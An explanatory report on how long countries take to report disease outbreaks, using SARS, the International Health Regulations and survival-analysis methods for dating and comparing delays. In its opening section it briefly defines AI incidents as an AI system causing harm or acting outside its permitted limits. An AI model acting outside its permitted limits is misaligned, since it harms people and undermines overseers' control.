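# How long countries take to report disease outbreaks, what makes them faster, and what this suggests for AI incidents

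## What outbreak reporting delay means and why it happens

Outbreak reporting delay is the time between the start of a disease outbreak and when health authorities or the public learn of it. A patient falls ill, a doctor notices something odd, a laboratory identifies the germ, a ministry informs the World Health Organization (WHO, the health agency of the United Nations), and at some point an official or a journalist makes the news public. Together these steps often take weeks. In *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016) found a median of 32 days from the first symptoms to the first public report across almost 350 outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. Researchers can measure the same delay for any incident with a first event and a first public report, including AI incidents, in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its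 permitted limits.

### The stages of an outbreak

Onset is the date of the first known symptoms or, if nobody recorded that, the date of the first medical visit. Investigators usually work it out afterwards by asking the earliest patients they can find when they fell ill. The date is therefore often an estimate, and it becomes earlier if investigators find an earlier case.

Discovery is the first time someone able to act on an outbreak recognises it. The discoverer is usually a clinician, a hospital or a local health office, but may be a journalist or a foreign laboratory.

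Officials often announce an outbreak before laboratory tests have confirmed which pathogen is causing it. In the data of Kluberg and colleagues, the median time to laboratory confirmation was 36 days, slightly longer than the median time to public communication. Announcing early and waiting for confirmation both carry risks. When hospitals in Surat, in western India, admitted patients with signs of pneumonic plague in September 1994, officials declared an outbreak at once instead of waiting a week for laboratory results. Cash and Narasimhan (2000), in *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases*, write that as many as 500,000 people fled the area, and that an Indian institute later reported that none of the cases met WHO's bacteriological standard for plague.

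Notification is the formal report to a responsible authority. A local office notifies the health ministry, which notifies WHO through an office that each state designates for this.

Public communication is the first report of an outbreak that anyone can read or hear. *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* (Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues, 2012) counts the first spoken or written report to the public, local or international, from any person, organisation or website. By this definition, a doctor's remark to a local newspaper can count, and it can come well before any notification.

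Response covers isolating patients, tracing their contacts, vaccinating and advising travellers. Local health workers usually begin it, sometimes before any notification, and WHO and its partner institutions may join later.

Researchers take most of their dates from four channels:

- Disease Outbreak News is WHO's own public bulletin of outbreaks, which it has published since 1996.
- ProMED, founded in 1994, is a service on which expert moderators post reports from local observers, the press and officials, without needing any government's clearance.
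- The Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), which Canada's public health agency runs, gathers online news about health hazards in several languages and sorts it.
- HealthMap is a largely automated website that collects official and informal reports and classifies them by disease and place.

### SARS as an example

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) is a pneumonia caused by a coronavirus that was unknown when it appeared in southern China. A timeline WHO published during the epidemic puts the first known case in Foshan, Guangdong Province, on 16 November 2002 (WHO, 2003). Eleven days later, on 27 November, GPHIN alerted WHO to a possible influenza outbreak in southern China, according to *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025). WHO then asked the Chinese authorities for information.

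Accounts differ on how China responded. Ge writes that the Chinese government dismissed WHO's request. Heymann and Rodier (2004), in *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS*, say that WHO asked on 5 and 11 December and received a detailed answer on 12 December. According to that answer, Chinese influenza monitoring sites had examined 23 virus samples, all but one were influenza type B, and the number of cases was normal for the season. WHO found this reassuring. The second account probably deserves more weight, because Heymann and Rodier both worked at WHO and they give dates and sample counts. It also fits investigators' later conclusion that Guangdong seems to have had two outbreaks in late November, one of influenza and one of small, scattered, seemingly unrelated clusters of pneumonia that now looks like the first wave of SARS. The November alert may have picked up the influenza,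 in which case it goes too far to say that WHO knew of SARS eleven days after onset.

The next public sign was a ProMED post on 10 February 2003. Tsai, Tseng and colleagues (2013), in *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks associated with country transparency?*, treat this post as the moment the world first learned of the disease. On the same day, WHO's Beijing office received an email about an infectious disease in Guangdong that had supposedly killed more than 100 people. On 11 February, the health bureau of Guangzhou, the provincial capital, told the press that there had been more than 100 cases over more than a month. That day, 87 days after onset, the Chinese health ministry reported 300 cases and 5 deaths to WHO. A day later, the ministry added that the outbreak was coming under control.

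Another month passed before WHO warned the world. Its experts at first feared a new strain of influenza, especially after Hong Kong reported H5N1 bird flu in two people on 20 February. In late February an infected physician travelled from Guangzhou to Hong Kong and passed the virus to residents and international travellers (McAlarnen, Smith and colleagues, 2014, *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags in Global Outbreak Reporting*). He travelled after China's official report, so an earlier global alert might still have made a difference. WHO issued its first alert on 12 March and a second on 15 March. The second named the disease and gave doctors a definition for recognising it. A network of laboratories then identified the virus within a month, according to the Bulletin of the World Health Organization (2003). WHO declared the outbreak contained on 5 July. By Tsai and colleagues'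 count, 8,422 people had fallen ill and 916 had died.

How long the delay was depends on where one stops the clock:

| End point | Date | Days after onset |
|---|---|---|
| Automated alert reaches WHO (for influenza) | 27 November 2002 | 11 |
| Post on ProMED | 10 February 2003 | 86 |
| China's official report to WHO | 11 February 2003 | 87 |
| WHO's first global alert | 12 March 2003 | 116 |

Averages over many outbreaks vary in the same way. Kluberg and colleagues found medians of 20 days from onset to discovery, 32 days from onset to public communication, and 49 days from onset to publication in WHO's bulletin. Tsai and colleagues measured how much earlier outbreaks of bird flu and H1N1 influenza appeared on ProMED than in WHO's bulletin, and found a mean gap of about 4 days. That gap leaves out the time before an outbreak appeared in either source, so "reporting delays" of 4 and 49 days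 don't necessarily conflict.

### Why days matter

An outbreak that spreads from person to person tends to grow exponentially in its early weeks. If the number of cases doubles every *d* days, one case becomes 2^(*t*/*d*) cases after *t* days. With a doubling time of 5 days, one case becomes 2⁴ = 16 after 20 days, the median time to discovery, and 2^6.4, or about 84, after 32 days, the median time to public communication. Cases grow about fivefold in the 12 days between. At this growth rate, reporting an outbreak one day earlier means about 13% fewer cases when it is reported.

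This calculation is only a rough guide. Growth slows when people change their behaviour or when the germ has fewer easy ways to spread, and some infections, such as most human cases of bird flu, hardly pass between people. SARS grew far more slowly than this. Doubling every 5 days for 87 days would have produced more than 170,000 cases in Guangdong, where the ministry reported 300. For a disease like that, a late report matters less for the number of local cases than for the chance that an infected traveller carries the disease abroad in the meantime.

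### What states have to report

The International Health Regulations are the treaty that obliges states to notify WHO of serious health events. The version in force during SARS dated from 1969, with later revisions. It required states to report cholera, plague and yellow fever within 24 hours, but no other diseases, so they did not have to report a new pneumonia. Cash and Narasimhan point out that WHO had no means of enforcing even these requirements, and Ge adds that it could not alert its members to an outbreak without the affected country's consent.

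States had agreed in 1995 to revise the treaty, but the work was slow until SARS made it urgent. They adopted the new text in May 2005, and it took effect on 15 June 2007. It replaced the list of three diseases with a general duty to report any event that may amount to a public health emergency of international concern. National authorities have 48 hours to assess a report of an urgent event, and then 24 hours to notify WHO if the event meets the criteria.

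These deadlines cover only part of the delay. The 48 hours begin when a report reaches the national authorities, which can be long after the first patient falls ill. A government can therefore meet both deadlines even if nobody noticed the outbreak for two months.

The new text also gave WHO more freedom to act on its own. Article 9 allows it to consider unofficial sources such as ProMED or the press. If a state then fails to cooperate, Article 10 allows WHO to share its information with other states "when justified by the magnitude of the public health risk". A government that doesn't report an outbreak can therefore no longer count on WHO to keep it quiet. It is harder to tell whether these changes shortened delays.

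Further amendments, in force since September 2025, added a higher alert level for a "pandemic emergency" and a mechanism to coordinate funding, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*. They do not bind every state. The United States rejected them in July 2025. The Netherlands is rejecting them until its parliament approves them, according to an April 2026 government letter to the Dutch Senate. Austria has lodged an objection, and according to a 2026 document of the Austrian Parliament, the amendments do not bind the country while the objection stands.

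### Why delays happen

Governments report outbreaks late for two broad reasons: either they could not detect the outbreak, or they detected it and did not want to report it. Cash and Narasimhan described both in 2000, and most later research is in some way an attempt to tell them apart.

The first depends on surveillance capacity, meaning the staff, laboratories and reporting systems that let a country notice an outbreak. Developing countries largely lack trained people, diagnostic laboratories and the money to run them. The text of the Regulations published by the Council of the EU requires each state to build the capacity to detect, assess and report events within five years of the treaty's entry into force there. But money does not solve everything, because a new disease can be mistaken for a familiar one. In December 2002, China's influenza monitoring appeared to be working well because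 it was detecting influenza, the disease it was set up to find.

The second explanation is that countries have an incentive to delay. A country that reports an outbreak gives its neighbours time to prepare, but it may face closed borders and lose trade. Most estimates put India's losses from the 1994 plague report at more than US$2 billion. The risk of such losses gives a health minister a reason to wait for another laboratory result before reporting.

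The delay in reporting SARS could be explained by officials withholding information or by surveillance missing the outbreak. Tsai and colleagues attribute the late release of information to the Chinese government's fear of political and economic consequences. Heymann and Rodier write that national surveillance failed to identify the outbreak early enough. Cases appeared in small, scattered clusters in the middle of an influenza season, which supports Heymann and Rodier's explanation. Guangzhou officials said the disease had been spreading for more than a month, which suggests that somebody local may have known for some time, although officials could also have reconstructed that history just before they spoke.

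The total of 87 days is not enough to tell whether the delay came from weak surveillance or reluctance to report. The date of discovery would help more. A long wait before discovery points to weak surveillance, while a long wait between discovery and the first public report is consistent with reluctance. The second wait doesn't prove reluctance, because going public also depends on whether officials have grasped how severe the outbreak is and whether they believe an announcement will help control it, as Kluberg and colleagues note. An honest official who mistakes the first twenty cases for a bad flu season won't announce an outbreak either.

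## How to date an outbreak's stages and compute the delay

Researchers need dating rules that can separate a slow discovery from a slow announcement across hundreds of outbreaks, most of them far less well documented than SARS. *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan, Brewer and colleagues, 2010) set out the rules behind much of this research and applied them to outbreaks from 1996 to 2009. Kluberg and colleagues reused the rules for outbreaks up to 2014.

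### Choosing the outbreaks

Chan and colleagues started from WHO's Disease Outbreak News and left out six kinds of event:

- ongoing, endemic or seasonal diseases
- isolated or single cases
- diseases that occurred only in animals
- foodborne outbreaks
- events that did not arise naturally, such as bioterrorism and laboratory accidents
- health events that were not infectious

One reason to leave out endemic diseases, which are always present in a place, is that they have no first case from which to start counting. Other researchers include them and define the start differently. The review *Detection of infectious disease outbreaks in twenty-two fragile states, 2000-2010* counts from the first patient's symptoms if a single case is enough to be a potential outbreak, and otherwise from the day cases crossed an outbreak threshold. The "7-1-7" target asks health services to detect an outbreak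 within 7 days of its emergence, report it to the authorities within 1 day, and complete seven early response actions within another 7 days. Its rule for endemic diseases is similar to the review's. In *Evaluation of response to a cholera outbreak in January 2024*, a Ugandan case study that uses the target, an endemic disease "emerges" when its incidence has risen by a set amount above the usual level.

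The choice of start date can change the delay a great deal. Suppose the first cholera patient of the year falls ill on 1 May, cases cross the threshold on 20 May, and the district health office notices the outbreak on 25 May. The delay is 24 days if counted from the first patient's illness but 5 days if counted from the threshold.

Leaving out single cases can remove some of a country's fastest detections from the data. If the country finds and isolates the first patient before anyone else falls ill, there may never be a second case.

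The rules also affect which diseases are in the sample. Of the 347 outbreaks that Kluberg and colleagues analysed, 93 were cholera, even though it is endemic in many countries, and yellow fever and H5 bird flu accounted for 39 each. These three diseases make up about half the sample, and 54% of all the outbreaks were in Africa. The median delay from this sample may be a poor guide to, say, a new respiratory disease in Europe.

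Each outbreak also needs a location. Chan and colleagues' data page gives the initial one. If they did not know it, or if reports named several places, they chose the place with the most illness or death, or the one named first in the report. An outbreak that crossed a border can therefore be assigned to only one country.

Finally, each outbreak needs a start date, and many have none. Chan and colleagues had 398 outbreaks, and *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications*, which uses the same database, found no estimated start date for 117. That leaves 281, the number Kluberg and colleagues carried over. For 2010 to 2014, they identified 73 more outbreaks that met the criteria and found start dates for 66. They dated a larger share partly because they searched Google, Google Scholar and PubMed for missing dates, which Chan and colleagues had not done.

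### Dating each stage

For each stage, Kluberg and colleagues list the kinds of event that count and take the earliest one with a known date.

| Event | Onset | Discovery | Public communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| First symptoms | yes | | |
| Hospital admission or medical visit | yes | yes | |
| Preliminary or final laboratory confirmation | | yes | |
| Notification of WHO | | yes | |
| Announcement by a local authority figure or medical professional | | yes | yes |
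| Alert or declaration of an epidemic | | yes | yes |
| Report from WHO, ProMED, HealthMap or GPHIN | | yes | yes |
| Earlier announcement that a later report mentions | | yes | yes |

Under these rules, everything that counts as public communication also counts as discovery. An outbreak's discovery date therefore can't be later than its communication date, and every outbreak with a communication date should also have a discovery date. Kluberg and colleagues have 346 communication delays but only 342 discovery delays, so they seem to have dropped or overridden a few dates.

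The hospital visit causes more trouble, because it can count as both onset and discovery. For example, a patient gets a fever on 1 March and goes to hospital on 5 March, and a doctor there sees a pattern and raises the alarm on 20 March. If the coder knows when the fever began, the discovery delay is 4 days. If the earliest recorded date is the hospital visit, onset and discovery fall on the same day and the delay is zero. In both cases, nobody recognised the outbreak until 19 days after the fever began.

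This matters most when trying to tell weak surveillance from reluctance to report. Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a viral disease, first appeared in Saudi Arabia in 2012. Kluberg and colleagues write that about three months passed between the first known patient's visit to a doctor and the announcement because there was no definitive laboratory diagnosis. A coder who follows the list would date discovery to the visit and count the three months as delay between discovery and public communication. The delay would then look like reluctance to report, although the cause was a failure to identify the virus.

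Some published discovery delays may have this problem. For WHO's Western Pacific region, which includes China and Vietnam, Kluberg and colleagues found a median delay of only 5 days to discovery, compared with 19 days to public communication. A seriously ill person might wait about five days before going to hospital, so the figure may partly measure how soon patients saw a doctor. To measure when somebody recognised the outbreak, a researcher should date discovery from the first alarm, laboratory result or notification, and use the hospital visit only as a substitute for the onset date.

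Public communication is easier to define, but its first instance is hard to find. Kluberg and colleagues looked for it only in WHO's bulletin, ProMED, HealthMap and GPHIN. If a village radio station reported an outbreak and none of these picked it up, the communication date is too late. For 33% of outbreaks, the first public communication they found was WHO's own report, which may have come much later than the true first one because WHO generally waits for laboratory confirmation and the consent of national authorities. *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* relied on ProMED posts alone, and it was difficult to decide consistently which source had come first.

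A researcher studying a single outbreak can record more stages. *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* follows an outbreak of a relative of the Ebola virus in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. It dates the earliest documented symptoms, the first signal from the community, official notification, laboratory confirmation and official declaration, and counts the calendar days between them. The first community signal can mark discovery, so a researcher doesn't have to use a hospital visit as a stand-in.

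Once the stages are dated, each delay is the difference between two dates, with onset as day 0. Negative delays are worth looking for. *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* excluded one outbreak because its estimated start came after its public announcement.

### Summarising the delays

Most outbreaks become known within weeks, but a few take many months, and those few pull up the mean. The public health analyst Heather Allen studied 101 human and animal outbreaks from 1998 to 2008 and found a mean of 32 days to detection but a median of 13, according to MDedge's *widespread infection outbreaks pose biggest detection challenge*. The median measures how long a typical outbreak took, and it stays the same whether the slowest outbreak took 200 days or 600, which helps when the dates of the slowest outbreaks are uncertain.

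Kluberg and colleagues used bootstrapping to estimate how much a median could vary by chance. A computer randomly draws a new sample of the same size from the observed outbreaks, allowing repeats, and calculates its median. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of these medians form a confidence interval. For all outbreaks, the interval for the median discovery delay runs from 16 to 25 days. For the Eastern Mediterranean region, with 39 outbreaks, it runs from 6 to 41 days, so that region's median of 26 days could easily be far off. The intervals account only for chance in sampling, so wrong dates and missing outbreaks can put the true value outside them.

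Medians have one disadvantage, which is that they do not subtract. Kluberg and colleagues' medians are 20 days to discovery and 32 days to public communication, and it is tempting to conclude that outbreaks typically stay unannounced for 12 days after discovery. Three invented outbreaks with the same two medians show why this can be wrong:

| Outbreak | Days to discovery | Days to public communication | Gap |
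|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 40 | 38 |
| 2 | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 32 | 2 |
| Median | 20 | 32 | 2 |

The difference between the medians is 12 days, but the median gap is 2 days, because the same outbreak may not be in the middle of both columns. The difference between the means does equal the mean gap. Here the means are about 17.3 and 31.3 days, and the mean gap is exactly 14 days. A researcher who wants the typical gap has to calculate the gap for each outbreak and then take the median.

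### Modelling the waiting time

A median gives one point in the distribution of delays. Researchers use survival analysis to compare whole distributions, or to study how the delay changes with the year or the country. Medical statisticians developed these methods to study how long patients live. In this case, the survival time is how long an outbreak goes until someone first reports it.

Let *Y* be the delay in whole days. The survival function *S*(*t*) is the probability that an outbreak is still unreported after day *t*:

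*S*(*t*) = Pr(*Y* > *t*)

It starts near 1 and falls towards 0, and the median delay is the day on which it drops to one half. The hazard *h*(*t*) is the probability that the report comes on day *t*, given that it has not come before:

*h*(*t*) = Pr(*Y* = *t* | *Y* ≥ *t*)

The functions *S* and *h* can each be computed from the other. An outbreak remains unreported after day *t* only if it is not reported on any day through day *t*, so *S*(*t*) is the product of the daily chances of not being reported, (1 − *h*(0)) × (1 − *h*(1)) × … × (1 − *h*(*t*)).

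The simplest model has the same hazard *p* every day. For a delay of *y* days, the outbreak must go unreported on *y* days in a row, from day 0 to day *y* − 1, and then reach the public on the next. This gives the geometric distribution:

Pr(*Y* = *y*) = *p*(1 − *p*)^*y*, with mean (1 − *p*)/*p*

The mean delay can be well above the median even when the chance of a report is the same every day. If that chance is 5%, the mean delay is 0.95/0.05 = 19 days. The median is 13 days because, counting from day 0, the chance of a report by day 13 is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%.

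McAlarnen and colleagues used this model and let *p* depend on features of the country, such as press freedom. They estimated an expected lag of 13.3 days for China in 2003 and 5.7 days in 2009. Setting (1 − *p*)/*p* equal to each lag gives daily chances of about 7% and 15%. These lags are much shorter than Kluberg and colleagues' median of 32 days, probably because of the starting point. McAlarnen and colleagues count from the "first record" of an outbreak, and they have lags for 318 of Chan and colleagues' outbreaks, although only 281 had a start date. At least 37 of the lags must therefore start from another date, which is likely to be later than onset.

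In practice, the hazard (the daily chance that a still-unreported outbreak gets reported) is rarely constant. *Factors influencing the timeliness of reporting highly pathogenic avian influenza outbreaks* gives a survival curve for bird flu in Europe in which 74% of outbreaks were still unreported after 7 days, half after 10, a quarter after 19 and a tenth after 45. These figures imply a hazard of about 4% a day in the first week, 12% between days 7 and 10, and less than 4% after day 19. One plausible explanation is that people take a few days to notice sick birds, most farms then report quickly, and the outbreaks still unreported after three weeks are those that are hard to spot or that someone is reluctant to report.

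Cox regression, which Chan and colleagues and Kluberg and colleagues both used, allows for this. The hazard can rise and fall over time in any way, and each characteristic *x* of an outbreak multiplies it by a constant factor:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × e^(*βx*)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the hazard of an outbreak with *x* = 0, and the data determine *β*. If *x* is 1 for outbreaks in one group and 0 for those in another, e^*β* is the hazard ratio between the groups. Kluberg and colleagues used the onset date, in days, as *x*, and multiplied *β* by 365 before taking the exponential to get the hazard ratio from one year to the next. For example, a *β* of 0.000147 gives a yearly ratio of about 1.055.

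### Reading a hazard ratio

A hazard ratio of 1.5 means that, on any given day, an unreported outbreak in one group is 1.5 times as likely to become public as one in the other group. If the hazard is constant, the median delay is roughly inversely proportional to it, so a ratio of *r* divides the median by *r*. A ratio of 1.5 therefore shortens a median delay of 30 days to 20, a reduction of one third rather than 50%.

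Yearly ratios multiply. A ratio of 1.05 that holds for ten years gives 1.05^10, or about 1.63, and cuts the median by about 39%.

| Hazard ratio | If one reads it as a percentage cut | Actual cut in the median under a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 5% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 33% |
| 1.63 (1.05 a year for ten years) | 63% | 39% |
| 1.84 | 84% | 46% |
| 2.01 | 101% | 50% |

The mistake is harmless for ratios close to 1 but grows quickly as they move away from it, and it appears in published research. Kluberg and colleagues compared outbreaks before and after June 2007, found a hazard ratio of 1.84 for discovery, and described it as an 84% reduction in the discovery delay. In the same paper, they also report a ratio of 2.01 for a different cut-off year. Read the same way, that would be a 101% reduction, which is impossible because people would have to discover outbreaks before they began.

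The formula 1 − 1/*r* assumes a constant hazard. In Cox regression, a hazard ratio of *r* raises the whole survival curve to the power *r*. On the European bird flu curve, a ratio of 1.5 would move the median to the day on which 63% of outbreaks were originally still unreported, because 0.63^1.5 is about 0.5. The median would therefore fall from 10 days to roughly 8, a cut of only a fifth, whereas the formula gives a third. The cut is smaller because the hazard on that curve is low in the first week, so multiplying it by 1.5 saves little time. Readers can't work out how many days were saved from a hazard ratio alone, so papers should report the medians as well.

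Cox regression also relies on the hazard ratio being the same on every day of the delay. Suppose a new law makes officials announce outbreaks promptly once they know of them but doesn't help doctors notice them. The hazard might then double after the third week but stay the same before it. A single ratio would average the two effects and would not be accurate for either period. Plotting the two groups' survival curves side by side is a simple way to notice this.

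### Errors in the onset date

The onset date depends on how thoroughly investigators look for early cases. In 2017, the mosquito-borne disease chikungunya spread in Lazio, the region around Rome. *Reporting delays of chikungunya cases during the 2017 outbreak in Lazio region* describes how investigators traced the earliest symptoms to 26 June, 72 days before anyone detected the outbreak. They found that 189 patients, almost half of those with a known onset date, had fallen ill before detection. If the investigators had stopped at a patient who fell ill on 15 August, they would have calculated a delay of 22 days.

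Better investigation therefore lengthens the measured delay. If two countries notice outbreaks equally fast, the one with the better investigators looks slower. Similarly, a country that improves both its detection and its investigations over time may show no progress.

Kluberg and colleagues acknowledge that their dates are imprecise. They think the errors probably make delays look too long, but hardly affect the hazard ratios because they stayed similar from year to year. Both points are open to doubt. When nobody recorded the first symptoms, they use the date of a hospital visit, which comes later and makes the delay look too short. Missing an announcement makes it look too long, and it isn't clear which error is larger. Judging by the numbers, the method also changed, because they searched the scientific literature for missing start dates only for the newer outbreaks. Journal articles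 usually appear after a full investigation, so they probably give earlier onsets than the first news reports do. This would make reporting of recent outbreaks look slower and hide some of the improvement.

One remedy is to use the onset date officials gave in the first public report and ignore later corrections. The dates then all come from the same point in the investigation, though they are not very accurate. Another is to estimate the start with a model. *Using early detection data to estimate the date of emergence* (Jijón, Czuppon and colleagues) estimates when the first infection occurred from the dates of the early reported cases. Infection comes before symptoms, so delays measured from that date will be longer than delays measured from onset, and mixing the two would be a mistake.

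### Recent outbreaks that are not yet in the data

A dataset that closes on 31 December can include an outbreak that began on 1 December only if it became public within 30 days. The most recent outbreaks in any dataset are therefore those reported quickly, and delays seem to shorten towards the end even if reporting has not become faster. Statisticians call this right truncation. *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* describes the same effect in counts of infections, where the latest figures look too low because some reports have not yet arrived. According to *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, researchers rarely correct for it properly.

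In the global studies, an outbreak enters the data only when WHO publishes it. A rough calculation suggests that the resulting truncation could seriously distort the last year's median and still have little effect on the long-run trend. Suppose that outbreaks begin evenly throughout the year, and that the time to WHO's bulletin has a constant hazard and the 49-day median that Kluberg and colleagues found. At the end of the final year, about 19% of the outbreaks that began that year would still be unpublished, compared with about 1% of those that began during all 19 years of their study.

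Statistical corrections exist, but they have to assume something about how the delay changes over time, for instance that it is constant. *Potential adjustment methodology for missing data and reporting delay*, on HIV surveillance in Europe, explains that researchers cannot estimate the delay distribution without such an assumption. This is a problem because researchers often want to find out whether the delay is changing. Leaving out the last few months is simpler and usually safer. Kluberg and colleagues classed communication delays of more than 117 days as extreme, so leaving out outbreaks that began in the last four months or so would remove much of the problem.

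### Outbreaks that nobody reported

Outbreaks that never became public are not in the data. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes two ways individual infections can be missed. In under-ascertainment, an infected person never seeks care, perhaps because the illness is mild or the clinic is far away. In underreporting, the person sees a doctor, but the doctor misses the diagnosis or fails to report it. In the paper's illustration, 1,000 reported cases correspond to about 3,300 infections. Whole outbreaks can be missed in the same ways, and governments can also conceal them.

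Researchers can sometimes correct a count of infections with a multiplication factor, as Gibbons and colleagues do, but there is no similar factor for delays because nobody knows how long an unreported outbreak would have taken to become public. WHO's choices add to the problem. *The World Health Organization's Disease Outbreak News* (2022) collects all 2,789 reports that the bulletin published from 1996 to 2019 and describes their content as subjective.

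If every country missed the same share of its outbreaks, comparisons between countries might survive. Concealment makes this unlikely. Here are eight invented outbreaks in two countries, of which country B concealed two:

| Outbreak | Country | Days from onset to public report | In WHO's bulletin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 20 | yes |
| 2 | A | 28 | yes |
| 3 | A | 35 | yes |
| 4 | B | 10 | yes |
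| 5 | B | 14 | yes |
| 6 | B | 40 | yes |
| 7 | B | no report after 365 days | no |
| 8 | B | no report after 365 days | no |

A researcher using the bulletin sees only six of the eight outbreaks. Among those six, the median delay is 28 days in country A and 14 in country B, so B seems to report twice as fast. When all eight are included, A's median is still 28 days but B's is 40. The exact delays for the concealed outbreaks don't affect these medians, as long as they are longer than 40 days.

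Including the concealed outbreaks also reverses which country has the higher hazard. In the geometric model, the best estimate of the daily chance *p* of a report is the number of reports divided by the total number of days on which a report could have come. An outbreak with a delay of *y* days contributes *y* + 1 days, because day 0 counts. Country A has 3 reports in 86 days, or 3.5% a day. From the bulletin alone, country B has 3 reports in 67 days, or 4.5% a day, and the hazard ratio of B to A is 1.28. B's two concealed outbreaks each add 365 days without a report, which lowers its rate to 3 reports in 797 days, or about 0.4% a day, and the hazard ratio to 0.11.

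Survival analysis handles outbreaks 7 and 8 well if the researcher knows about them, because "still unreported after 365 days" is usable information, which statisticians call a censored observation. It can't account for outbreaks the researcher has never heard of, but the researcher can calculate how many hidden outbreaks would overturn a result. In this example, one hidden outbreak in B would raise its median only to 27 days, which is not enough to reverse the order of the medians, but two would reverse it. If a few hidden outbreaks could reverse a ranking, and the country at the top has a history of concealing outbreaks, its short delays are weak evidence that it reports quickly.

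## How to judge whether delays have shortened since the 1990s

Health workers and officials discovered outbreaks much faster in 2014 than in 1996, and the public heard of them somewhat faster. Two global studies support this, but they share most of their data. The cause of the improvement is less clear. Both studies end in 2014, and no comparable global study seems to cover the years since.

### The total change from 1996 to 2014

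Chan and colleagues measured delays in 281 outbreaks from 1996 to 2009. The median delay was 23 days to discovery and 32 days to public communication. The yearly hazard ratios were 1.073 for discovery and 1.062 for communication, where a ratio above 1 means that delays shortened over time. Kluberg and colleagues added 66 outbreaks from 2010 to 2014. Across all the outbreaks, the medians changed little, at 20 and 32 days, but the yearly ratios fell to 1.055 and 1.025.

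A yearly hazard ratio of 1.055 compounds to about 2.62 over the 18 years from 1996 to 2014. If the hazard is constant, this means the median delay fell by 62%. The table gives the total change for each ratio, using 13 years for the earlier study.

| Period and delay | Yearly hazard ratio (95% interval) | Total cut in the median (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2009, discovery | 1.073 (1.038–1.110) | 60% (38–74%) |
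| 1996–2009, public communication | 1.062 (1.028–1.096) | 54% (30–70%) |
| 1996–2014, discovery | 1.055 (1.034–1.076) | 62% (45–73%) |
| 1996–2014, public communication | 1.025 (1.006–1.045) | 36% (10–55%) |

If the overall medians describe the middle of the period, the discovery delay fell from about 32 days in 1996 to 12 in 2014, and the communication delay from about 40 days to 26. A co-author of the 2010 study wrote in a commentary for MDedge that the median time to discovery was 30 days in 1996 and 14 in 2008. Dividing 30 days by the yearly ratio of 1.073 for each of those 12 years gives 13 days in 2008. This close match supports the estimated fall in the discovery delay, although there were only about 20 outbreaks a year.

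Progress slowed after 2009, especially in public communication. The table shows a smaller total improvement in public communication over 18 years than over 13, but the intervals overlap and are too wide to conclude that delays grew again after 2009. The more thorough search for start dates after 2009 probably also made the newer outbreaks look slower. Kluberg and colleagues say progress slowed because there was less room left for improvement. This is plausible where the median delay was already a few days, but less so for public communication, where it was still 32 days.

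Popular accounts of these results can mislead. Time magazine reported in 2010 that discovery now took 15 days on average, while the study's median was 23 days. Both can be right, because the median covers all 14 years and the lower figure seems to describe the latest ones. The claim in TED's *Larry Brilliant helps detect pandemics* that a potential pandemic could stay hidden for 167 days in 1996, but for only 23 days in 2009, is harder to defend. It seems to compare an unusually slow outbreak with a typical one, because 167 days is more than five times the 1996 median and 23 days is the median for the whole period. If the claim were true, the yearly hazard ratio would be about 1.16, more than double the improvement that Chan and colleagues found.

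### Differences between regions

Kluberg and colleagues also calculated medians and yearly ratios for each of WHO's six regions:

| Region | Median days to discovery | Median days to public communication | Yearly ratio, discovery | Yearly ratio, public communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 27 | 43 | 1.05 (1.02–1.08) | 1.01 (0.98–1.04) |
| Americas | 18 | 23 | 1.06 (0.99–1.13) | 1.03 (0.97–1.10) |
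| Eastern Mediterranean | 26 | 39 | 1.08 (1.01–1.15) | 1.06 (1.00–1.13) |
| Europe | 20 | 31 | 1.04 (0.96–1.12) | 1.02 (0.95–1.10) |
| South-East Asia | 13 | 15 | 1.06 (0.97–1.15) | 1.03 (0.94–1.11) |
| Western Pacific | 5 | 19 | 1.07 (1.01–1.14) | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) |

Discovery became faster in every region, although in three of them the confidence interval includes 1, so chance could explain the improvement. Public communication became significantly faster only in the Eastern Mediterranean and the Western Pacific, which account for 87 of the 346 outbreaks. In Africa, where about half of the outbreaks happened, the ratio was 1.01. Over 18 years, that would cut the median delay by about 16%, compared with 75% in the Western Pacific and 36% globally.

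Regional estimates can also change a great deal when a few more outbreaks are added. For public communication in the Eastern Mediterranean, Chan and colleagues found a yearly ratio of 1.201, which would mean that delays fell by about 91% in 13 years. With five more years of data, the ratio fell to 1.06.

### Extreme delays

Very long delays also became rarer. Kluberg and colleagues counted a delay as extreme if discovery took more than 102 days or public communication took more than 117. After 2007, the average number of extreme discovery delays fell from 2.5 a year to none, and the average for extreme communication delays fell from 2.4 to 0.75. Part of the drop is because the sample shrank from about 20 outbreaks a year before 2010 to about 13 afterwards, but that alone would have reduced the number of extreme delays by only about a third.

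Kluberg and colleagues conclude that extreme delays "have been eliminated", but this depends heavily on the cut-off. The West African Ebola epidemic began in Guinea. According to *The geography of waiting*, an article on Ebola surveillance in East Africa, the first patient probably died on 28 December 2013 and WHO received notification on 23 March 2014. That 85-day delay is below both cut-offs, but by then the virus had reached Liberia and Sierra Leone.

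### Did the International Health Regulations make reporting faster?

Kluberg and colleagues compared outbreaks before and after June 2007, when the revised Regulations took effect. The hazard ratio for discovery was 1.84 (95% interval 1.44–2.35), which means the median delay fell by about 46%, assuming a constant hazard. The ratio for public communication was 1.18 (0.93–1.49), which is not statistically significant.

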